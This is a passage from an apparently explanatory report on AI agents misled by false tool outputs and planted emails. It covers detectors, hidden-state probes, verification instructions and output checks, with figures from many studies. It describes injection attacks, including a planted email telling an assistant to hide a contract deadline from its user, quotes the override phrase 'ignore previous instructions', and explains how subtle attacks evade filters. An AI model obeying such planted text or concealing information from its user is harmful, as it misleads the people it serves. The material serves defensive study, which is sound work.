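A further experiment may help explain why a model would write down the right number and then give the wrong one. For six of the models, Yang and colleagues put the same false arithmetic results in the user's message instead of a tool return. Adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%, so the models could evidently reject these numbers. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including whether the agent had the tool at all. The original instructions told the agent to use the tool to solve the problem, so perhaps it treated the tool's number as the answer the user wanted. With search and the sub-agent, moving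 the false content to the user's message made little difference.

The models' internal activations also contain a strong signal of whether a number they accepted was false. Yang and colleagues took the activations of three open-weight models just after the code executor returned a result, and trained simple classifiers on them to distinguish runs in which the model accepted a correct number from runs in which it accepted a false one. Given one run of each kind, the classifiers ranked the run with the false number as more suspicious at least 99.3% of the time. The task was arithmetic, where a model can often estimate the result itself. The signal may be much weaker for a fact the model can't estimate, such as a supplier's deadline.

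Using that signal to improve answers proved difficult. The researchers shifted the activations in the direction associated with false returns while the model was writing. A small shift reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption of false returns from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy when given them from 23% to 29%. The largest shift cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy with correct returns fell from 100% to 10%.

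### When a check returns more bad evidence

An agent that doubts a tool's output can call the tool again, but whether this helps depends on what the second call returns. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) studied this with ToxicBench, a set of data analysis tasks in which software alters what a tool returns but not the underlying table. In one example, Store B has the highest revenue, $450,000, but the altered output attributes that amount to Store A. Checking whether the amount is reasonable wouldn't reveal the error, but rereading the table would.

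On 118 tasks with a GPT model, returning false data to the agent reduced its success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software that ran the agent. The tables usually had fewer than ten rows, so checking them would have been easy.

In a separate comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent succeeded on 89% of the tasks when it received one false return. Running it a second time and taking the second answer raised this to 100%. On the second run, the agent wasn't told to verify anything and didn't see its first answer. But the software altered only one return, so the agent usually received unaltered data the second time.

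Tao and Yin then made the false returns recur, with probabilities from 25% to 100%. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a relevant check after receiving false data and still gave the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had also returned false data. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but an automatic comparison found the correct answer in only one of those runs. So in most of these cases, the agent failed because checking a bad source again did little good, not because it ignored good evidence.

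In a smaller experiment on 24 tasks that used public data, agents that received clean data in a second stage were right in 48 of 48 retries and 47 of 48 reviews of the earlier work. When the second stage also returned false data, they were right in none of the retries or reviews. The assistant in case B would also get false data again, however many times it fetched the mail.

### Distrusting good tools

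Agents also have to decide when to check, and they don't always choose well. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 a set of 31 mathematics problems and altered at most one tool return in each run. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku and 81.5% for Sonnet. When the agent could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result, accuracy was about 80% for both, largely because the agents rarely asked. They used the reviewer in 7 of 54 runs and were right in all 7. (They may have asked mainly when the error was already obvious.)

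Making every agent reconsider its answer before submitting it brought accuracy to 100% for both models. In 11 of the 55 runs, however, the agent repeated the same call and received the correct value, because the fault occurred only once. The problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool. In one, the agent worked out for itself that 2x² − 2 equals 16 at x = 3 and rejected the tool's answer of 88/5.

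Under this policy, each model wrongly flagged a correct tool return in 1 of 31 clean runs (3.2%), though this didn't reduce final accuracy. With so few runs, the true rate for either model could be anywhere from almost zero to about 17%. Even a 3.2% rate would mean around 320 false alarms in 10,000 clean runs.

Agents can also become less accurate by distrusting correct information. When Yang and colleagues told agents to compare search results with their prior knowledge, average accuracy when the results were correct fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. For Qwen3-30B, it fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. An agent that relies more on its own knowledge will reject more false results, but also more true ones, especially when the facts have changed since its training.

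### Do instructions to verify help?

Yang and colleagues found that an instruction to verify reduces adoption, whereas Kraishan found that an instruction to check has no effect on detection. The two results look contradictory, but the researchers tested different instructions and measured different things. The other two studies tried further variations:

| Study | Instruction | Models | Measure | Without and with the instruction |
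|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | If a return conflicts with prior knowledge or the task, make one different kind of check | Six models | Adoption of false content | Search: 75.4%, 70.0%. Sub-agent: 39.0%, 35.2%. Code: 40.2%, 30.4% |
| Kraishan | After every call, briefly check that the result is as expected | Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning | Silent faults that the agent treats as a problem | 60.6%, 59.6% |
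| Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi | Before finishing, check the reasoning, tool use and answer (a separate, compulsory step) | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 | Correct final answers | Haiku: 72.4%, 100%. Sonnet: 81.5%, 100% |
| Tao and Yin | Treat the first answer as an untrusted claim and check it against the data (a second run) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Successful tasks | 89%, 90% |

The instruction from Yang and colleagues applies only once the agent has found a conflict. They tell the agent what to do next, and specifically not to repeat the same query. Some models already expressed many doubts in their reasoning, so this could help without making the agents any better at noticing conflicts. Kraishan tells the agent to look for problems but doesn't say what to do about them.

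Detection and adoption rates can also change independently. An agent that silently recalculates a false number and gives the right answer lowers the adoption rate, but Kraishan's method would count the fault as missed. If an agent remarks on a strange value and then repeats it, the fault would count as both detected and adopted.

The effect also depends on the model. With the code executor, the instruction from Yang and colleagues lowered adoption by 29 points for GPT-5.4-nano and made almost no difference for Gemma-4-31B. Kraishan tested two versions of a single model, and the test was small, with roughly 93 silent faults in each group. If the runs were independent, chance alone could produce a difference of about 14 points in either direction, so the test could easily have missed an improvement as large as those Yang and colleagues found.

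Tao and Yin's result needs similar caution. Automatic scoring gave agents with a verification instruction 90% and a plain second run 100%, but when human annotators scored a subset of 20 tasks, both methods reached 100%. The instruction may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it worked better than trying again.

Asking an agent to verify information seems worthwhile if it has another source to check. The average benefit in the largest study was 4 to 10 points, which left adoption of false search answers at 70%. Reliability labels from the tool's provider helped about as much. When Yang and colleagues labelled every false search result as low-reliability and told the agents to consider the label, the agents still adopted 70.3% of the false answers. Training has been no more successful so far. The best method reduced adoption by less than 5 points, and showing GPT-OSS-20B examples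 of agents resisting false tool outputs raised its adoption rate from 68.8% to 78.6%.

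## Can malicious text be recognised when it is read?

An operator can run a separate detector on every email, web page and tool output, either before the text reaches the agent or just before the agent acts on it. In published tests, several of these detectors catch most planted instructions. They have much less evidence to detect when the planted text makes false claims but contains no instructions. Because attacks are rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate detector can be false.

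### Patterns and small classifiers

The simplest detector is a list of suspicious phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". A trained classifier is more flexible. Its developer trains a small language model on many passages labelled malicious or harmless until it gives the malicious ones higher scores. The operator then chooses a threshold and blocks any text that scores above it. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is one such classifier. Its larger version has only 86 million parameters, so running it on every input takes little compute.

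In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the phrase patterns in prompt-shield, his own open-source tool, on 8,276 attacks from three public collections that he hadn't used to design it. The patterns caught 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2% of the attacks in each collection, respectively. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35 to 45% of subtler attacks without such wording. The collections contained only attacks, so the tests couldn't measure the false-positive rate.

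Munirathinam tested for false alarms on 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. Pattern matching wrongly flagged 3 of them (0.9%). Adding a detector that also recognises reworded versions of known attacks raised the number to 13 (3.8%). His test closest to office mail used 50 business documents generated from templates, 30 of which contained a reworded injection. A combination of detectors caught 22 of the 30, and the published scores imply two false alarms among the 20 clean documents. That is a false-positive rate of 10%, but with so few documents the true rate could be from about 1% to 32%.

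Some trained classifiers have much better reported results. Munirathinam cites one, PromptSentinel-X, with 98.49% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Its test had 465 records, so 0.5% means one or two false alarms. The test records came from the same collection as the training data, which makes the task easier than checking a stranger's email. None of these tests used a sample of real traffic.

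### A language model with written rules

An LLM judge can compare a passage with what the user asked for. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge that runs after the agent proposes an action but before the agent carries it out.

AgentWatcher first looks for the text that led to the action. Language models use internal weights called attention, which control how much each earlier token affects a later one. AgentWatcher measures the attention from the action's tokens to each part of the outside text and keeps the three passages with the most, about 210 tokens each. A second model, with 4 billion parameters, then receives those passages, the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules about what counts as an injection. It writes a short explanation, answers yes or no, and copies out the suspected instruction if the answer is yes.

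Selecting passages helps because some detectors get worse as documents get longer. In one test with long government reports, openly worded injections succeeded 86% of the time without a detector. PIGuard, a trained classifier, reduced this to 80%, and Meta's PromptGuard didn't reduce it. AgentWatcher reduced it to 6%.

Wang and colleagues report how often attacks succeed and how many clean tasks the agent completes, instead of true-positive and false-positive rates. Their figures can be converted into similar rates if a detector's only effect is to stop runs. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, attacks succeeded 22% of the time without a detector and 1% with AgentWatcher, so AgentWatcher stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have succeeded. The table also includes WASP, a set of simulated web tasks, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a general-purpose LLM judge.

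| Detector | AgentDojo: successful attacks stopped | AgentDojo: completed clean tasks lost | WASP: successful attacks stopped | WASP: completed clean tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 41% | 45% | 16% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 73% | 3% | 58% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 68% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
| AgentWatcher | 95% | 3% | 94% | 0% |

These percentages are rough, because the published figures have only two decimal places and agents vary from run to run. They are also not rates per tool return, since one task can involve many returns. But the differences between detectors are large. PIGuard barely hindered the agent on AgentDojo but made it nearly useless on the web, so a false-positive rate measured on one kind of content may be badly wrong for another.

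AgentWatcher takes about 8 seconds per check on a data-centre chip. Wang and colleagues suggest using it only before actions listed as risky.

### A gate on tool returns

An operator can also check each tool return before the software adds it to the context. The check can pass the text on, remove part of it, block all of it or refer it to a person. If the check succeeds, the malicious text never reaches the agent. But the check happens before the agent proposes an action, so unlike AgentWatcher, it can't use that action as evidence.

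A gate's accuracy depends on the detector inside it. The most relevant of Munirathinam's collections is InjecAgent, which has 2,108 injections in simulated tool responses. His patterns caught 85.2% of them, but the collection has no clean responses on which to measure false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested PromptArmor, which removes suspicious passages before the agent's model receives them. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 22% to 14% without reducing the number of clean tasks completed.

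### The model's hidden states

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, or hidden states. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, tested whether these numbers reveal that an injection is present. They recorded the hidden state h at one layer of the model, after it had processed a tool return and before it wrote its first token. They then trained a probe, which is a simple formula that turns the hidden state into a score:

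score = w · h + b.

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high when the latest tool return contains an injection and low when it doesn't. The probe therefore detects exposure to an injection, whether or not the agent obeys it.

The researchers trained probes for eight open-weight models on AgentDojo runs with two types of attack in two simulated environments. They then tested the probes on environments, attacks and agent instructions not used in training. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exposed case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

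These are strong results, but AUROC doesn't tell an operator how many attacks the probe catches at a tolerable false-positive rate. For a rough idea, suppose the scores of clean and exposed cases form two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

and at a false-positive rate of 0.5%,

true-positive rate = Φ(d − 2.576),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The probe for GLM-5.2, with an AUROC of 0.949, would catch about 40% of injections. The one for Kimi-K3, at 0.977, would catch about 60%. To catch 90%, a probe would need an AUROC of about 0.997. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the actual rates could be better or worse.

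Dong and colleagues also used the probe to trigger a defence. When the probe's score passed a threshold, the software began the model's reasoning with a short warning about injections. On a difficult set of attacks, this cut the attack success rate against Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to zero, while the model's success rate on clean tasks fell from 92.4% to 89.7%. With the warning on at every step, clean success fell to 82.4%. The model's hidden states seem to have contained usable evidence of the injection, but without the warning the model often obeyed the injection anyway. Similarly, the models in the previous section accepted false arithmetic results even though their activations showed a difference.

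An operator who rents a closed model can't read its hidden states. As a workaround, Dong and colleagues ran other models' traces through a small model, Qwen3-8B, and used a probe that reads Qwen3-8B's hidden states. It did about as well as probes that read each model's own hidden states.

The test runs were still simulations, and 16% to 25% of the GLM-5.2 cases contained an injection, which is probably a far higher share than in an ordinary inbox. Attackers who adapt to a published detector also often defeat it.

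### When a filter has to detect a lie

Many test attacks are openly worded. A typical one from AgentDojo tells the assistant to send money to an account before doing what the user asked. In March 2026, OpenAI argued that the most effective real attacks increasingly look like social engineering. Its example, from 2025, is an email that reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. It lists routine tasks and says the assistant is authorised to look up employee profiles and submit details to a compliance system.

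OpenAI says that filters usually miss fully developed attacks like this one, because detecting them is "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context. The email's tone is ordinary, so identifying it as malicious would require knowing whether the meeting took place and whether the company uses that compliance system.

OpenAI doesn't say how often filters miss these attacks. Munirathinam's results also suggest that filters miss them, since his patterns did much worse on attacks without override wording, but a list of phrases was bound to fail on those. AgentWatcher and the probes might do better because they don't depend on particular phrases. Their tests mainly used instructions clearly unrelated to the user's task, so the results don't settle whether they would.

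The argument applies fully to case B. An honest email about a postponed deadline could match the false one word for word, so the total variation distance is zero for any filter that reads only the email. AgentWatcher's rules mostly describe instructions and requests, and the email has none. One rule covers text that draws attention to specific information. It might flag "please note that the contract is now due on Wednesday", but it would also flag the same words in an honest email.

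The argument is weaker in case C. The planted email tells the assistant to hide a deadline from its own user and mark a message as read. A filter could flag this without checking any facts, and the instructions match AgentWatcher's rule against requests that go beyond the task. But Wang and colleagues also have a rule that treats content as harmless if it comes from the source the user named. In their example, the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, so instructions in Alice's email don't count as an injection. The user in case C named the whole inbox, so the rule, read literally, would exempt the planted email too. Without such a rule, the judge might flag every email in which a colleague writes "please add this to your calendar". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless instructions can be inherently hard to tell from malicious ones.

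An attacker could also get a similar result without giving an instruction. If the planted email claimed that both sides had already signed the contract, a conscientious assistant might leave out the deadline without being told to. A filter that is good at finding instructions therefore gives attackers a reason to use false statements instead.

OpenAI concludes that developers should also limit the damage a misled agent can do, just as companies cap the refunds a support worker can issue.

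### Filters weaker than the model

Filters can also fail because they lack computing power. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about filters that run much faster than the model they guard. Most operators want a filter this fast because they have to run it on everything.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create, but nobody can solve them without a certain amount of computing time. Cryptographers have proposed such puzzles, but their security depends on unproven assumptions. The theorem also assumes a sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. It concludes that, for some language model, there are adversarial prompts that can make the model produce harmful outputs and that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent prompts.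 Generating these adversarial prompts takes about as long as generating the innocent ones.

The theorem proves that some such model and prompts exist, which doesn't mean that every fast filter fails. Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The theorem covers only filters that work from outside the model, so it doesn't rule out detection by a probe on the model's hidden states.

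Ball and colleagues consider prompts that draw harmful outputs from an untrusted model, whereas the inbox assistant is an honest model that reads planted data. Their filter fails because it lacks the computing power to find what is in the prompt. In case B, even a filter with unlimited computing power would fail, because the email doesn't contain the true deadline.

### A million tool returns a day

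Suppose a company's agents receive a million tool returns a day and 1 in 10,000 is malicious. Its detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which would be good by the standards of the tests above. The detector catches 90 of the 100 malicious returns, but it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the roughly 5,090 alerts are therefore real, a precision of 1.8%. If each alert took two minutes to check, the company would need about 21 people working full time, and 10 malicious returns a day would still get through.

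The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the right number surely differs between an internal database and the open web. The same detector gives these results at other rates:

| Share of returns that are malicious | Real alerts per day | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 180,000 | 4,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
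| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

The first row is close to the proportion of injections in the data that Dong and colleagues used.

If 1 in 10,000 returns is malicious, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 clean returns, for half of its alerts to be real. To be 95% confident that a detector meets that rate, a tester would need about 33,000 clean examples, even if none of them raised a false alarm, and Munirathinam's set of harmless prompts had 339.

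The company could let the gate block flagged returns automatically, but it would then block about 5,000 legitimate returns every day. If one of them was the supplier's email, the user would get a summary without the contract deadline, as in case C.

A better option is to run a fast detector first and a slower one on whatever it flags. Running AgentWatcher on a million returns would keep about 95 chips busy all day, while running it on only the first detector's 5,090 alerts would take one chip less than 12 hours. Suppose the second detector catches 95% of the malicious returns and wrongly flags 3% of the clean ones. About 86 real alerts and 150 false ones would remain, for a precision of 36%. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, though both may well flag an unusual but legitimate email.

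### Successful attacks are getting rarer

Newer models are better at ignoring planted instructions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. For the earlier Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate with 15 attempts was 20.0%. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed, and replaced an older one on which the Claude models scored almost perfectly.

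OpenAI's own figures for indirect injections differ. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports an average success rate of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, from an August update to the model's system card. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's robustness score for the newer GPT-6 Sol as 97.13%, which implies that about 2.9% of attacks succeeded. The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.77% and 20.0%, come from different attacks and counting methods, so only results from the same test are worth comparing.

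Gray Swan, a safety company, runs independent tests. In December 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for another open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. An operator's choice of model can therefore matter more than its choice of filter.

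Some of the low rates depend on safeguards around the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. These rates don't measure how often the safeguards interfere with ordinary web pages. Repeated attempts also help attackers. In a test where the older Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

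Users benefit when fewer attacks succeed, but staff then have to check more alerts to find each hijacked agent. Suppose the company's agents used to obey 20 of the 100 malicious returns each day and now obey 2. There are still about 5,090 alerts a day, because the detector flags malicious text whether or not the agent obeys it. If the detector also catches 90% of the successful attacks, staff used to find a hijacked agent about once in every 280 alerts and now find one in about every 2,800.

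The attacks that still succeed against the new model may also be harder to recognise. Suppose 80 of the 100 malicious returns are blunt and 20 are subtle, and the filter catches 92% of the blunt ones and 40% of the subtle ones, roughly in line with Munirathinam's results. If a fifth of each kind succeed against the old model, that makes 20 successful attacks, of which the filter misses about 4. If only 2 attacks succeed against the new model, both subtle, the filter misses about 1. Fewer attacks get past both the model and the filter, but the share of successful attacks that the filter misses rises from 18% to 60%.

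This example assumes that attacks that fool the model also tend to fool the filter. There is some reason to expect this. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. But Dong and colleagues found that attacks that fool the model don't always fool the probes used to detect them. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite injections and saved the versions that succeeded against Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B. The existing probes recognised these versions with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992, but the rewriting was aimed at the agent, not at the probe.

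## What can checks on the output catch?

An operator can also check what the agent produces before a tool runs or before the user reads the answer. These checks are good at catching malformed tool calls, secrets in known formats and code that fails its tests. They can catch some claims that the agent's sources don't support. But the summaries in cases B and C are well formed and harmless to read, and nearly everything in them comes from the mail.

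The table shows how the usual checks would treat the three summaries if each check worked as intended:

| Check | Question it answers | A: clean mail | B: false date | C: hidden deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and schema validation | Is it well formed? | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Content filter | Is it forbidden? | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Groundedness check | Do the sources support it? | Pass | Pass | Pass, unless it counts the deadlines in the mail |
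| Self-consistency or semantic entropy | Does the model keep saying it? | Pass | Pass | Pass, if the planted email works every time |
| LLM judge that reads the same mail | Does it look right? | Pass | Pass | May notice the planted email, or obey it |
| Comparison with the signed contract | Is it true? | Pass | Fail | Fail, if it looks for missing deadlines |

### Malformed, forbidden or broken

A schema lists the fields an output must have and their types. If the tool that marks mail as read requires a message number, software can reject any call without one. This check makes very few mistakes, because the schema defines what counts as well formed. Zhang and colleagues recommend applying it to tool returns as well, to flag unexpected fields, wrong types and oversized strings. Then a field that should contain only "true" or "false" can't carry a sentence of instructions. But a date field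 can still contain the wrong date, and the call that marks the contract email as read in case C fits its schema.

A content filter looks for material that the operator never wants in an output, such as abuse or passwords. Access keys are among the easiest to find because many services issue them with a fixed prefix and length. A confidential paragraph or a deadline left out of the output is harder to find because it has no such pattern.

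If the agent writes code, automated tests can check it. A function that should return 12 but returns 13 is wrong, whether the cause was an attack, a false document or a mistake by the model. But tests miss errors in behaviour they don't cover, and they are often faulty themselves, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. They also stop being independent evidence if the agent can edit them.

### Do the sources support it?

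Groundedness checks compare the answer with the material the agent read. Microsoft recommends them in its guidance on monitoring AI systems. *GRACE* (2026) describes a common method that splits the answer into claims and checks each against the source. For the summary in case A, the claims would be that the expense report is due on Thursday and the supply contract on Friday. A model then estimates whether the mail entails each claim, meaning that someone who read the mail would conclude the claim is true. If the assistant had invented a third deadline, no email would support it and the check should catch it.

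How well this works varies a lot. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) tested a groundedness score, based on how much the model attended to the source while writing, on summaries of clinical documents. The AUROC for detecting unsupported passages was 0.77 for one model and 0.59 for another. The score was more useful for finding the worst passages. Of the 20 passages ranked most suspicious for each model, an LLM judge labeled all 20 as hallucinations for the first model and 15 for the second.

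In case B, the check passes because the false email supports the summary. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) labels each claim separately for faithfulness to the context and correctness about the world. Some tests deliberately measure only faithfulness. FaithEval, for example, includes passages that contradict common sense, such as one stating that wood is magnetic. According to *aiXamine* (2025), the test measures whether the model sticks to the passage anyway.

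A groundedness check can even flag a true answer. If the assistant in case B took the correct deadline, "Friday", from a saved note, a check that compared its answer only with the mail would flag it.

*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) used entailment to look for poisoned documents in a retrieval system, which searches a collection and adds the best matches to the model's context. Entailment alone raised no false alarms, but most detections came from other signals. Even with those signals, the system caught at most 40% of the poisoned documents when several kinds of poisoning were mixed. It also raised false alarms on clean questions whose search results included a poisoned document. Each run had only 15 poisoned samples, so these figures are rough.

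A groundedness check can miss the omission in Case C because it starts from the claims in the answer, and the summary makes no claim about the contract. A checker could refute the words "one deadline" by counting the deadlines in the mail, but the same summary without those words would pass. Catching the omission then requires a check that starts from the mail, like the earlier monitor, which lists the deadlines there and looks for each one in the summary.

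### Does the model keep saying it?

A model that doesn't know an answer may give a different one each time. Self-consistency checks ask the same question repeatedly and treat disagreement as a warning. The difficulty is that answers can differ in wording but not in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning first. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, a simple version of the measure is

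semantic entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

Suppose the mail about the supply contract is vague, and the assistant is asked ten times when the contract is due. It answers Friday five times, Thursday three times and Monday twice. The entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

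Now suppose an attacker plants an email that clearly gives the deadline as next Wednesday, and all ten answers repeat it. The answers form one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. The corrupted answer therefore scores as more reliable than the uncertain answers it replaced.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar, wrong one. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't help when a model's outputs are systematically bad.

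Models can also be consistently wrong without an attacker. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues usually sampled ten answers per question in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026). All the sampled answers had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions that models got wrong, depending on the dataset. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62. Other recent results are mixed. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60, while *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports 0.65 to 0.88 for small models.

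Under the rough bell-curve approximation used earlier for hidden-state probes, an AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to catching about 31% of wrong answers at a 5% false-positive rate, and an AUROC of 0.62 corresponds to catching about 11%.

A measure based on token probabilities did better for GPT-5.4, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.81. But it can also fail when a model is confidently wrong. Depending on the dataset, 21 to 56% of the consistent wrong answers had less token uncertainty than the typical correct answer.

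For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the answer into factual claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and have the model answer those questions again. This wouldn't help in case C, because the questions come from claims in the summary, and the summary omits the contract.

The operator could instead rerun the whole task ten times and look for differences in whether the summaries list the contract. Suppose the check raises an alert when at least two summaries include the deadline and at least two omit it. If a clean assistant omits it in 4% of runs, the false-positive rate is about 6%. The check catches 98% of attacks that remove the deadline half the time, 26% of those that remove it nine times in ten, and none of those that always remove it, because then all ten summaries omit it. Each summary would also take ten times as much computation, and the operator would have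 to prevent the extra runs from changing anything in the mailbox.

### How false documents affect uncertainty

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the example of the planted email. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) had a language model rewrite passages that answered 3,000 questions so that they were plausible but wrong. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times. They got most questions right nearly every time with the correct passages, but got many wrong nearly every time with the false ones. On questions that the models had mostly answered correctly without a passage, their token-level uncertainty stayed low even when the false passage made them mostly wrong.

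Retrieved documents can lower a model's uncertainty even if nobody has tampered with them. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, 2025) looked at questions where ordinary search results turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. For Llama 2, average semantic entropy on these questions fell from 4.19 to 3.41 with one search method and from 4.15 to 3.55 with another. (They calculate entropy differently, so these numbers aren't comparable with the 1.03 above.) Adding irrelevant documents also lowered average entropy.

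Deliberately poisoned documents had a similar effect in *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced two of five retrieved documents with poisoned ones and sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B. These answers had higher token probabilities and resembled each other more than answers generated from clean documents.

The effect is small for misleading passages that occur naturally. In *LODESTAR* (Hsu, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a model answered 5,008 questions from ten retrieved passages, one passage at a time. The average entropy of the first token was 1.22 nats for misleading passages and 1.33 for the rest. Choosing the answer with the lowest entropy improved accuracy overall, but it led to a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for choosing at random.

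Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, expected the opposite. They reasoned that a poisoned document would make the model less confident and raise its semantic entropy. They score a document's influence by taking the entropy with all the documents present and subtracting the entropy with that document alone. The first number is the same for every document, so the document that makes the model most consistent by itself gets the highest score. In 86% of the wrong answers they collected, this was the poisoned document, which fits the view that poison increases confidence. (Their published formula for entropy has no minus sign. If that isn't a misprint, the ranking would be reversed.)

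Two studies found that uncertainty rose instead. *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) altered users' questions before the model received them. In one set of tests, Mistral-7B's average token entropy was 0.34 without an attack, 0.78 when the alteration only told the model to answer wrongly, and 0.30 when it supplied a specific falsehood. The difference may arise because a model told only to be wrong has many possible answers. Classifiers trained on uncertainty measures distinguished attacked questions from normal ones with an average AUROC of up to 0.948. However, Case B is more like the attack that supplied a specific falsehood, which did not raise entropy in these tests.

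*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between token entropy and hallucination in 2,000 answers from a retrieval system. In 67 of 100 high-entropy failures, the top search result was on topic but factually contradictory. A false document can therefore leave a model uncertain, perhaps when it conflicts with other documents or with what the model learned in training. But all 100 failures had high entropy, so we can't tell from them how often false documents lead to confident mistakes.

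Combining uncertainty with a groundedness check could make matters worse. Soudani and colleagues multiply the uncertainty score by (1.20 − a), where

a = 0.05E + 0.05R₁ + 0.90R₂.

E measures how closely the answers with and without the documents agree. R₁ and R₂ measure how well the documents support the answer given without them and with them, respectively. On one set of ordinary questions, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76. If a poisoned document contradicts the model's correct answer and the model adopts the false one, E and R₁ are 0, R₂ is 1, and a is 0.90, so the correction cuts the uncertainty of the false answer by 70%. Soudani and colleagues state that they assume the documents are trustworthy.

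Most of these experiments tested small, often older models on short factual questions, so they don't show how large the effect would be for a current agent summarising an inbox.

### Asking another model

An LLM judge can assess qualities that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether a summary addresses the request. But if the judge sees only the summary in case B, next Wednesday looks as reasonable as Friday. If it also reads the mail, the false email misleads the judge for the same reason it misled the assistant.

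A judge helps most when its errors are independent of the assistant's. If an assistant accepts 20% of false emails and a judge independently approves 20% of the resulting errors, only 4% get past both. If the judge accepts the same false emails as the assistant, 20% still get past both. Using a different model as the judge might help, but that model would also have no way to determine the true date.

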